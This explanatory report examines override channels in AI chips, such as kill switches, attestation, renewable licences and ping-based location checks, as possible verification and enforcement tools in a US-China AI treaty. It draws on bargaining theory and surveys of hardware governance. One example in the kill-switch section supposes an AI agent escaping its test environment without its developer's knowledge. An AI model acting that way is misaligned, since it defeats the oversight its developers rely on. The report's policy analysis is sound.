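# Built-in Override Channels in AI Systems as Tools of Arms Control Verification

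## What an override channel is and why treaty proposals want one

An override channel is a mechanism built into an AI system that lets someone other than the operator query, limit or stop it. The operator is whoever runs the system from day to day, usually a company or a government department. The outsider might be the firm that made the chips, a national regulator or, in arms control proposals, a foreign government or an international body. Some channels only return information, such as a signed statement of which software a chip is running. Others reduce what the system can do. A kill switch is an override channel whose only function is to stop a chip, a data centre, a model or a weapon.

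The United States and China are the two leading AI powers. They distrust each other, and officials in both countries have said they worry about losing control of the technology. If the two ever agreed to limit AI, each would want to verify that the other was complying, and ordinary inspection would reveal little. Override channels might solve this problem by letting chips report on their own use, or by disabling them when a treaty body withdrew permission, but how well this would work depends on details of engineering and politics.

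### Chips, models and keys

AI chips are processors designed to do many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. A data centre is a building, or group of buildings, that houses computers and their power supply, cooling and cabling. The data centres that matter here hold thousands of AI chips.

Developers use the chips mainly to train models and to run them. In training, the computers process huge quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Training is expensive, but the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file and has suitable chips can run the model without paying for the training.

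Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and governs its basic operation before any user's program runs. A cryptographic key is, in effect, a very long secret number. Its holder can use it to digitally sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that holder and that nobody has altered it since. In an override channel, a chip can sign a report about itself, and its firmware can ignore any command that lacks the right party's signature. A signature doesn't guarantee that a message is true, since a chip with corrupted firmware might sign a false report.

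### Where a switch can sit

Kill switches have received most of the political attention in 2026, including bills in the US Congress that would require them domestically. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a short guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out the options for policymakers. It takes the idea from industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions turn dangerous. In AI, they argue, a switch can sit at many "intervention levels", from the physical infrastructure up to the software. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", meaning whoever has the technical control to carry out a shutdown, who need not be the developer or owner of the technology. Feldgoise and colleagues admit that the levels are approximate, but they are clear enough to show how much the choice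 of level matters.

Electricity is the lowest level. The data centre's operator or the utility that supplies the site can cut power to anything from a single chip to the whole building. In a September 2026 interview for *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told the journalist Peter Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Doing the same around the world, he said, would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

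A control inside the chip, by contrast, can be operated remotely. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, described to Hall a version in which each chip would operate only if it received a fresh message from "the authorities" every minute. The owner in CSET's sense is then whoever can issue valid messages, which might be the manufacturer, a government or a treaty organisation. The control could cover a single chip or every chip of that design.

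The data centre's operator and the companies that carry its traffic hold the network controls. These range from temporarily blocking one internet address to cutting the connections among a great many. They can keep a system from acting on the outside world, but disconnected chips can go on computing. At the level above the network, cloud companies, which rent out computing power or access to a model, can shut out one customer or all of them. Finally, a developer can withdraw or restrict the model itself on machines the developer controls, but has little power to do so if the weights are on someone else's machines.

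Feldgoise and colleagues' examples of incidents show that the right level of intervention depends on the incident. Blocking an address or closing an account may be enough to stop a criminal who misuses a commercial model. An AI agent that has escaped its test environment without its developer's knowledge may call for several broad measures at once, which would cause more disruption to everyone else. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to confirm that it worked.

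In a domestic emergency, the owner of the switch will often want the incident to stop, or will at least have to obey a court. (Vermeer doubts even this, because a shutdown would lose a company money and competitive position, so its incentives do not favour using the switch.) In a dispute between states, however, the people who control the power, the network and the cloud service are likely to answer to the government under suspicion. Treaty proposals therefore tend to build the override into the chip. Nitzberg's design is attractive here because the chips stop when messages from outside stop arriving, so a host cannot free them by cutting the connection. The design does not specify who "the authorities" are, which matters much more between two countries than within one.

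### What an inspector would see

Suppose two states agree not to train any model above a certain size, and each may send inspectors to the other's data centres. The inspectors can count the chips, read the electricity meter and examine the cooling plant, then estimate how much computing the site can do. They cannot tell from these measurements what the computing is for. Training a forbidden model, training a permitted one and answering customers' questions all use the same kinds of arithmetic on the same chips, and the hall looks the same after a job as it did before. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because uranium enriched for a bomb differs from ordinary reactor fuel in its mix of isotopes, and a laboratory can measure the difference in a speck of dust. A training run leaves behind a file, which the operator can copy elsewhere and delete from the site.

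Inspectors could ask for a site's logs, but the operator keeps the logs and could edit them. Inspectors could also demand to examine the programs, data and weights directly, but even an honest host would have good reason to refuse. An inspector who can read the weights may be able to steal them, and the same machines may hold customers' records or military work. Inspectors can't tell what the machines are computing by looking at them, but instruments can help somewhat. Training and inference tend to differ in how they draw power and move data between chips, and engineers are trying to turn such differences into evidence.

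Verification researchers therefore hope to prove a few agreed statements about a machine and keep everything else hidden. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* has three examples of what a state might prove:

- that a given set of chips is doing only inference and no training;
- that the model running on them is a particular one that has passed certain tests;
- that a training run is following code and data on which the parties have agreed.

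Outsiders would check the claim without receiving the weights, the training data, customers' data or the test questions. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds tools of this kind, which is a reason to give less weight to its confidence that such checks are possible. It expects states to keep using intelligence, whistleblowers and audits rather than rely on the tools alone. The research is fairly young. Amodo dates the field from a 2020 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google and several universities.

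An override channel in the chip could supply such proofs, but so could other equipment. Amodo's own pilot, on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips, includes devices that tap the network cables. A built-in channel differs because the path that carries reports out could also carry commands in, so a treaty's designers might hope to get both evidence and leverage from a single piece of equipment.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

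Diplomacy lags far behind these designs. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development, in which AI takes over the building of further AI. The request, as Amodo describes it, was for tools in general rather than a particular mechanism. The argument became much more public in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI progress needed to slow, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the call, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark floated mandatory kill switches, as Hall reported.

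Later that month Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington. Before the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue that would let each side notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The summit produced a similar agreement, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists seventh of the eight. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The AP judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

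The incident channel is a line for officials to talk on. Unlike the override channels defined above, it does not connect to any chip or give either side control over the other's machines.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Talks on AI safety were supposed to take place alongside the meeting, but little about them has come out. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) recounted with some sarcasm in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on the subject, which reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Euronews' headline that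 day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), suggests that the guardrails Trump had in mind did not include a worldwide regime.

The most specific commitment from Shenzhen is one that Bessent described on CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). At one point he said this applied to "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another he limited it to "major" military actions or operations, which is a much weaker commitment. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would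 work. Even a written promise would be hard to verify, because the country under attack may be unable to tell whether a person approved a strike or a machine launched it alone.

The United States and China have no agreement in force that includes technical verification of AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, says that the September arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and are not arms control. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary and non-binding steps of the kind that Washington and Moscow took in the Cold War to make accidents and misreadings less likely. That judgement predates Shenzhen by two weeks, but nothing in the public accounts of Shenzhen would change it. The evidence that no such agreement exists elsewhere is more indirect. Amodo would gain a lot from citing a working example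 in AI, but it cites nuclear verification instead, naming the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites in 1988.

Meanwhile, trade policy is pushing the two countries towards different hardware. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said in the same interview that Chinese customers were ordering few H200s, which he called the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind". Even so, a channel built only into American chips would cover a shrinking share of the machines Washington would most want to check, and Beijing could not use it to check American machines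 unless the United States agreed to share it.

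## Checking, stopping and binding: three different jobs

Even if both countries' chips carried an override channel, the two governments might want different things from it. A government that fears secret cheating wants evidence (verification). One that doubts it could react in time wants a way to stop the other side's machines (enforcement). One whose word nobody trusts might want a channel in its own chips to make its promises believable (commitment). A device that does one of these jobs well can be useless for another.

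Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping an agreement. The evidence doesn't have to be perfect. *AI Verification*, a CSET report (Mittelsteadt, 2021), borrows a test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that a state should be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Enforcement is the response, and covers preventing, stopping or punishing a breach. Commitment comes before both, when a state arranges matters so that breaking its word would be impossible or would harm its own interests.

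A kill switch alone lets A stop B's machine but gives A no evidence of what the machine was doing. Attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity, software, location or activity, provides evidence but does not stop the machine. An operating licence that lapses unless acceptable evidence arrives combines the two functions.

### A cap on training, in invented numbers

Suppose countries A and B agree that neither will use more than 10^25 operations, meaning single multiplications or additions, to train any one model. B declares 100,000 AI chips and hides another 5,000. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. (All these figures are invented.) Together, the declared chips would reach the cap in about 2.9 days and the hidden chips in about 58 days, so B could break the treaty with either group.

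A kill switch for the declared chips would let A stop a forbidden training run but not detect one. If B trains a forbidden model on those chips, A has no reason to use the switch unless another source, such as a spy, reports the run. A also learns nothing about the hidden chips from the switch. They may contain the same switch, but A can't address a stop order to chips it doesn't know exist. To stop them, it would have to stop every chip of that design, including those of customers in other countries.

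With attestation instead, A receives signed reports from 100,000 chips. If the reports include honest counts of operations and show which chips are working together, A can see within hours that a run is heading past the cap. B can still finish the run, and A can respond only with protests, sanctions or a forbidden run of its own. The hidden chips send no reports, so A can't tell from the reports whether they exist. The reports cover about 95 per cent of B's chips, but that doesn't make A 95 per cent sure of B's compliance, because a government that meant to cheat would do so on the other 5 per cent.

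If A renews each declared chip's licence only when that chip's reports are in order, a forbidden run on the declared chips ends at the next renewal. With a thirty-day licence, B could finish ten forbidden runs before the first lapse, but with a one-day licence it would get only about a third of the way through one. Hidden chips built with the licence mechanism also stop unless someone renews them, and a request to renew an undeclared chip would reveal that B had it. If B made the hidden chips at home without the mechanism, or bought them before it existed, A is no better off than with the kill switch.

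If the two countries had set the cap ten times higher, the hidden chips would need about nineteen months to reach it, and A's spies would have much longer to find them. So whether 5,000 hidden chips ruin the treaty depends on the cap as well as on the channel.

### Handing over a hostage

So far A has wanted the switch and B has put up with it, but B may also have its own reasons to let A hold it. In economics, the idea that a party can gain by giving up some freedom goes back at least to the 1950s. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) points out that companies have a legal "right" to be sued. Without this right, a company would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, since nobody could hold it to its word. Schelling's other examples are closer to arms control. Two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to wreck the island, and parties once exchanged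 hostages.

Making the island useless gives neither country power over the other, but a hostage gives power to whoever holds it. A chip that physically could not take part in large training runs would resemble the island. A switch in A's hands resembles the hostage, because B has given A the power to stop machines that B values and expects to lose them if B cheats.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) works out how valuable the hostage has to be. One party decides whether to trust another, who would gain R by honouring the trust and a larger amount, T, by abusing it. Before that decision, the second party can stake something it values at K and would lose by abusing the trust. The second party then does better by honouring the trust whenever K is greater than T − R. If a forbidden training run were worth $10 billion more to B than compliance (another invented figure), B would have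 to stand to lose more than $10 billion worth of computing.

The hostage can also be too valuable. In a fuller version of the model, a party sometimes loses its hostage by accident, even though nobody has cheated. A party that foresees this won't stake more than the agreement is worth to it. A missed message or a faulty sensor that stopped 100,000 chips would be such an accident.

A hostage can deter some cheating that the switch cannot stop directly. In the example, A cannot halt the 5,000 hidden chips, but if it learned of them it could halt the 100,000 declared ones, so B would risk twenty declared chips for every hidden one. The threat deters B only if B thinks A might learn of the hidden chips.

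In Raub's model, only the party who gives the hostage can cheat. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, also considers the holder's temptations. When a supplier buys special equipment to serve one customer, the customer posts a bond to protect the supplier against cancellation. But a supplier who gets to keep the bond has a reason to provoke a cancellation, or to find a technicality that counts as one. The best hostage for showing good faith is therefore one that the giver values highly and the holder doesn't value at all. Williamson gives the example of a king who must give one of his two daughters as a hostage and loves them equally. He would do better to offer the ugly one, because the holder will be less tempted to keep her.

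By that standard, AI chips make very poor hostages between rivals. B values them because they add to its military and economic strength, so A gains when they stop, even if A can't use them itself. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguishes credible commitments, which protect an exchange that benefits both sides, from credible threats, which belong to conflict and rivalry. A switch that a rival holds could easily be both a commitment and a threat.

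The threat can be used in disputes that have nothing to do with AI. Schelling describes negotiators who are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars when one side threatens a punitive tariff on something else. Similarly, A could let B know during a dispute about trade or territory that it might not renew B's licences. Sometimes the best protection is to be unable to comply. Schelling remarks that the secret ballot, though a nuisance to a voter who would like to sell a vote, protects one who fears coercion. A government that has no switch to hand over has some similar protection.

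A country can make a promise credible by giving a rival a switch that stops its AI chips, if the chips are worth more to it than cheating would be, the rival can tell whether it has cheated, and the rival would lose by using the switch without cause. If the rival would gain by using the switch, or threatening to, whether or not the country had cheated, the arrangement invites extortion. The rival's restraint is the hardest condition to arrange. Each country could hold a switch over the other's chips, though the one that depended less on AI would have less to lose. They could also begin with switches over only a few thousand chips each. Schelling illustrates the value of small steps with two donors who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other pays too. Each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid, but if they split the sum into many small payments, neither ever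 risks more than one of them.

### Evidence that helps an enemy

Even a channel with no stop function reveals information that could help a rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their arms mainly because monitoring that reveals enough to show compliance can also reveal enough to endanger the state that submits to it. A state could usually prove compliance by letting its rival look around, but a rival who searches a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

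In their formal model, A monitors and B might arm. B can invest in arms secretly in any round, at a cost k, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, A finds out at once. If it fails, A still detects it with probability τ, which measures how good the monitoring is. A deal deters secret cheating when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the two sides' combined savings from avoiding an arms race or a war under the deal, W is what B could expect from a conflict after arming, V is what B gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward that B risks losing, and the right side is its gain from trying to arm. Better monitoring raises τ, which raises the left side, and the minimum openness the deal needs is the level at which B no longer gains by cheating.

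There is also a maximum, because B's openness may improve A's prospects in a conflict. Beyond some point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and B, foreseeing this, refuses to open that far. If the maximum is lower than the minimum, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring gives A no military advantage, some deal is always possible, however tempting cheating is, and the monitoring never has to be perfect.

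Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. These cases and the Cold War show that the problem has arisen in very different settings. They are less useful for judging how often it is decisive, since Coe and Vaynman picked only three settings and history contains many failed negotiations.

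The problem is worse when the banned activity resembles a civilian one, when a state can carry it out quickly at many sites, and when those sites hold other secrets. The first and last conditions apply to large data centres. Attestation is appealing because it might raise τ while revealing almost nothing else to A. If engineers could build a system that did this, Coe and Vaynman's result would be a strong argument for it.

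Adding a kill switch has the opposite effect, because A could enter a war by turning off 100,000 of B's chips. But it might help if B broke the deal openly, which the model also allows, by expelling the monitors and then arming. With a lapsing licence, B would lose the use of its declared chips soon after the monitors left. Which effect is larger would depend on how much of B's economy and armed forces ran on those chips. The model also assumes that A's monitoring never accuses an innocent state, which is optimistic for any new hardware and especially for hardware that shuts chips down automatically.

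Vaynman's later work suggests that secrecy isn't the whole explanation. Her 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using override channels in a treaty comes down to five claims:

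1. Every relevant machine has the channel. This is false if a state keeps chips that predate the mechanism, buys chips secretly or makes its own without it.
2. The channel works as declared. This is false if a chip can sign an untrue report, or keep running after its licence has lapsed.
3. The other state can confirm this for itself. This is false if it has to take the word of its rival, or of a manufacturer that answers to its rival.
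4. What the channel reports bears on the treaty's rule. This is false if, for example, the treaty bans a dangerous ability and the chip only counts operations.
5. Nobody can misuse the channel. This is false if a thief can obtain the keys, or if the rightful holder can use them for purposes outside the treaty.

If all five conditions hold, two rivals could use the channel to check each other's compliance. If the channel can also stop machines, it could help bind the rivals to comply.

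A treaty differs from domestic regulation mainly in that each state must confirm for itself that the channel works. A national regulator can inspect a manufacturer's designs and prosecute it for lying, but B has no such power over A's chip industry. Independent confirmation also matters for commitment. Schelling calls binding oneself a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side can plainly see it. If A doubts that its switch over B's chips would work, B has accepted the risk that A will shut them down without gaining A's trust in return.

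Matching the rule to the report often involves a compromise. Schelling notes that when nobody can observe whether a party is keeping its promise, the bargain may have to refer to something that people can observe, as when a firm pays a salesman by sales because it can't measure effort. A cap on operations is a similar compromise. Governments worry about what a model can do, but they count operations because a chip might be able to count them.

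Not every design relies on all five claims. A bare kill switch sends no reports to match against the rule, so A needs evidence from somewhere else. Misuse matters less for a channel that only attests, because a thief might read or forge the reports but couldn't stop the machines. The claims also don't have to be true without exception. With the higher cap in the example, 5,000 chips outside the system might be tolerable.

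### Which mechanisms exist

Whether a channel works depends partly on engineering, and most designs exist only on paper. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews the literature and sorts 20 mechanisms into three groups. Monitoring detects what computing power is being used for, verification proves that claims of compliance are true, and enforcement constrains or penalises those who break the rules. Ansari rates each mechanism as deployable now, near-term (it needs engineering but no basic research), in need of research and development, or speculative. Some mechanisms have two ratings because they have an easy version and a hard one.

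| Mechanism | Ansari's heading | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud firms' usage and billing records | Monitoring | Deployable now |
| Software that recognises AI training | Monitoring | Deployable now with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Monitoring | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
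| Operation counters in chips | Monitoring | Needs R&D |
| Chip location tracking | Monitoring | Near-term in software; needs R&D in hardware |
| Chip registry and trade data | Monitoring | Near-term for a registry; deployable now for trade data |
| Attestation of workloads from a protected area of the chip | Verification | Needs R&D |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Verification | Needs R&D |
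| Separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case | Verification | Needs R&D |
| Remote attestation with renewable licences | Verification | Near-term on commercial technology; needs R&D against hostile states |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Verification | Speculative |
| Physical inspection | Verification | Deployable now |
| Cloud firms' power to refuse customers | Enforcement | Deployable now |
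| Limits on connections between chips | Enforcement | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Off-switches in chips | Enforcement | Needs R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Enforcement | Needs R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Export controls | Enforcement | Deployable now |
| Licences for large training runs | Enforcement | Deployable now for reporting; needs R&D in hardware |
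| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Enforcement | Deployable now in part; near-term in full |

Ansari's headings don't quite match the jobs described above. Monitoring and verification both supply evidence, and commitment has no heading. Two entries under verification could also stop a machine. The renewable licence makes a chip slow down or halt when it expires, and joint approval prevents training from starting until every required party has signed. A treaty negotiator who treated these only as sources of evidence would miss the leverage they give to whoever can withhold a renewal or a signature.

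The mechanisms usable today mostly suit a government dealing with companies on its own territory. For a multilateral treaty, Ansari prefers operation counters, proofs of training, guarantee processors, off-switches, controls on the supply of chipmaking equipment and physical inspection. The first four still need research. Drawing on earlier estimates, Ansari expects the most important chip mechanisms to take six to eight years or more from the start of development to wide use.

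These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, without an expert panel, and Ansari acknowledges that secret work by chip firms or intelligence agencies may be further along. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The split rating for remote attestation probably matters most for a treaty. Nvidia's H100 chip can already sign reports about itself, but this feature was designed to keep data private for companies that share a cloud, not to withstand a government that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory.

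## Attestation: what a chip can prove about itself

Attestation of the kind the H100 offers begins at the factory, where each chip gets a unique private key. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key and signs it with its own master key, called the root key. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute concludes from Nvidia's documentation that its processors already contain suitable keys, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

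To request a report, a verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip includes the number in its report, signs the report with its private key and returns it with the certificate. The verifier checks that the manufacturer signed the certificate and that the chip's key signed the report. The verifier can tell that the report is new because it contains the random number.

If the signatures are valid, the verifier can conclude that something holding the chip's private key has just signed the report. To conclude the report is true, the verifier must also believe that the key never left the chip and that the firmware filled in the report accurately. A chip can prove its identity fairly easily. Proving what firmware it runs is harder, proving where it is is harder still, and proving what work it has done is the hardest.

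### Which chip, and which firmware

A chip can prove its identity simply by signing a message. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that advanced AI chips can already do this remotely. In the example of countries A and B, A could regularly check that the 100,000 chips B declared still respond. If 300 of them stop responding, A can ask B about those serial numbers, though the chips may only be broken, switched off or disconnected.

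To show which firmware it loaded, the chip reports a fingerprint, a short number that its hardware calculates from the firmware at startup. Changing even one character of the firmware produces a completely different fingerprint. The verifier compares the signed fingerprint with that of an approved version, and a match shows that the chip loaded that version.

Somebody still has to decide that the approved version is trustworthy. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page by supporters of American chip tracking, points out that major cloud providers already use attestation to protect their customers' work. Those customers can trust Nvidia's account of what the firmware does, but a rival government would want to read the code and calculate the fingerprint for itself, and Nvidia might well refuse to share the code.

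### Where the chip is

Most proposals for checking a chip's location time its replies to a trusted "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip a signal, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. GPS isn't a workable alternative because satellite signals often fail to penetrate data centre walls and are too easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

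Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther away.

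Real networks are slower than this. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and every machine on the route adds a small delay. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance, so landmarks have to be fairly close to the data centres they check. Several landmarks can narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap.

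A quick reply shows that the chip, or at least its key, is near the landmark. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also delay the reply from a nearby chip.

The most thorough public assessment of the idea is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. It concerns American export controls, which since 2022 have barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. The report evaluates physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and three ways of locating a chip electronically, judging whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks, which time a chip's answers, meet all four criteria.

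Jacob Feldgoise and his coauthors then compared physical inspections and ping-based checks on cost. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many smuggled chips each method would catch. Ping-based checks caught at least as many chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. The team still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results, because a ping can only produce a lead.

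CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". Earlier estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, are hard to reconcile. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher total is under 3 per cent of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, for the 2027 fiscal year. That total excludes the cost of investigating the leads, which may be larger.

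The CSET report also argues that the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention. It estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so the method can't reliably distinguish between nearby data centres. It also can't show who is using a chip, so it would miss a Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that location verification also reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

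Poor accuracy might be a small advantage in a treaty. Coe and Vaynman argued that states refuse monitoring that would help an enemy attack them, and a position accurate to within 20 miles is not much use for targeting. A could still use it to detect that a declared chip had left the region where B said it was.

### What work it has done

A treaty that caps training needs evidence of what work chips have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an approach called "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets the verifier check the entries, and argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for anyone to have broken the rules.

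The register would have to be nearly complete. In the example of A and B, a forbidden run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. B's declared chips supply 72 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month, so B would have to account for more than 90 per cent of them to show that it had not done the run that month. If B could spread the run over a year, it would have to account for more than 99 per cent.

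B would also have to show that the entries are true. A could rerun a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results, but it would need B's code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, but admit this is "a tall order". Another possibility is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, the "guarantee processor" in Ansari's list. This processor would save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and compare them with the job B declared, and A would learn only whether they matched.

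Proving only which model a machine is running looks more achievable. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code and hides the data inside from outsiders, including the machine's owner. Nvidia sells a version called Confidential Computing. Two governments could use such an environment to confirm that the model an inspector tested has the same code and weights as the model in service. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. They also warned that the tests are immature, so an inspector could examine the right model and still fail to learn whether it is dangerous.

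### Who vouches for the chip

A signature proves only what the holder of the root key and the designer of the chip allow it to prove. The holder of the root key can certify any key as belonging to a genuine chip, whether or not the chip exists. The designer decides what the chip measures. A chip with no counter for operations can't attest to how many it has performed, and if the designer built the counter to skip some operations, the chip will produce a valid signature on a false total.

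A company that rents chips in the cloud can accept this, because Nvidia would lose a great deal of business if customers caught it cheating. Two rival governments are in a worse position, because Beijing would have to rely on an American company, subject to American law, for evidence about American compliance. Washington would have the same difficulty with chips from Huawei. Even for a purely American system, CSET recommends that a government-certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

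The other worry is the host country, which has physical possession of the chips. A tamper-evident device shows that someone has interfered with it, while a tamper-resistant device withstands the interference. A seal provides tamper evidence only if an inspector comes to look at it. A chip that foreign inspectors never visit has to rely much more on tamper resistance, above all to protect its private key. Scher and Thiergart point out that if someone extracted the key, the chip could appear to be somewhere it is not.

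Some designs put the secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. This would protect the key well, but a false alarm would destroy an innocent owner's expensive chip. In Raub's model, the risk of the same kind of accidental loss made parties unwilling to stake a valuable hostage.

How long all this would take depends a lot on the opponent. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheat is a well-resourced state. On that assumption they judge that:

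- inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if the host let them in;
- chips that attest to their own location would probably need better protection against tampering first;
- engineers could design and test one version of the tamper-proof secure processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips;
- the vast majority of the methods in their survey need years of research and development.

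The two-year figure was an estimate of how long the work would take if someone did it. Ansari's 2026 ratings still class the secure processor as needing research.

Avellar, by contrast, lists delay-based location checks among the measures that the United States could introduce in about a year. Those checks are meant to stop smugglers, and a check that a smuggler can evade is still worth having if evasion is expensive enough. A treaty partner with national laboratories could easily afford to evade it. Scher and Thiergart respond that access can often substitute for technology, so a state whose chips can't yet prove much could admit inspectors instead.

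### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon try location verification on a large scale. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still said there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

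Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions at length. Rehman wants the bill to be tougher and admits to having no legal background. Within a year of enactment (180 days in the 2025 version), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip.

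Under the March text, the mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site, and the Commerce Department chooses among them. A company's own assurance may also be enough. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists "company attestations" beside inspections and ping-based signals. Here "attestations" means statements from a firm, with no cryptography behind them. The Act could therefore come into force without adding an override channel to any chip.

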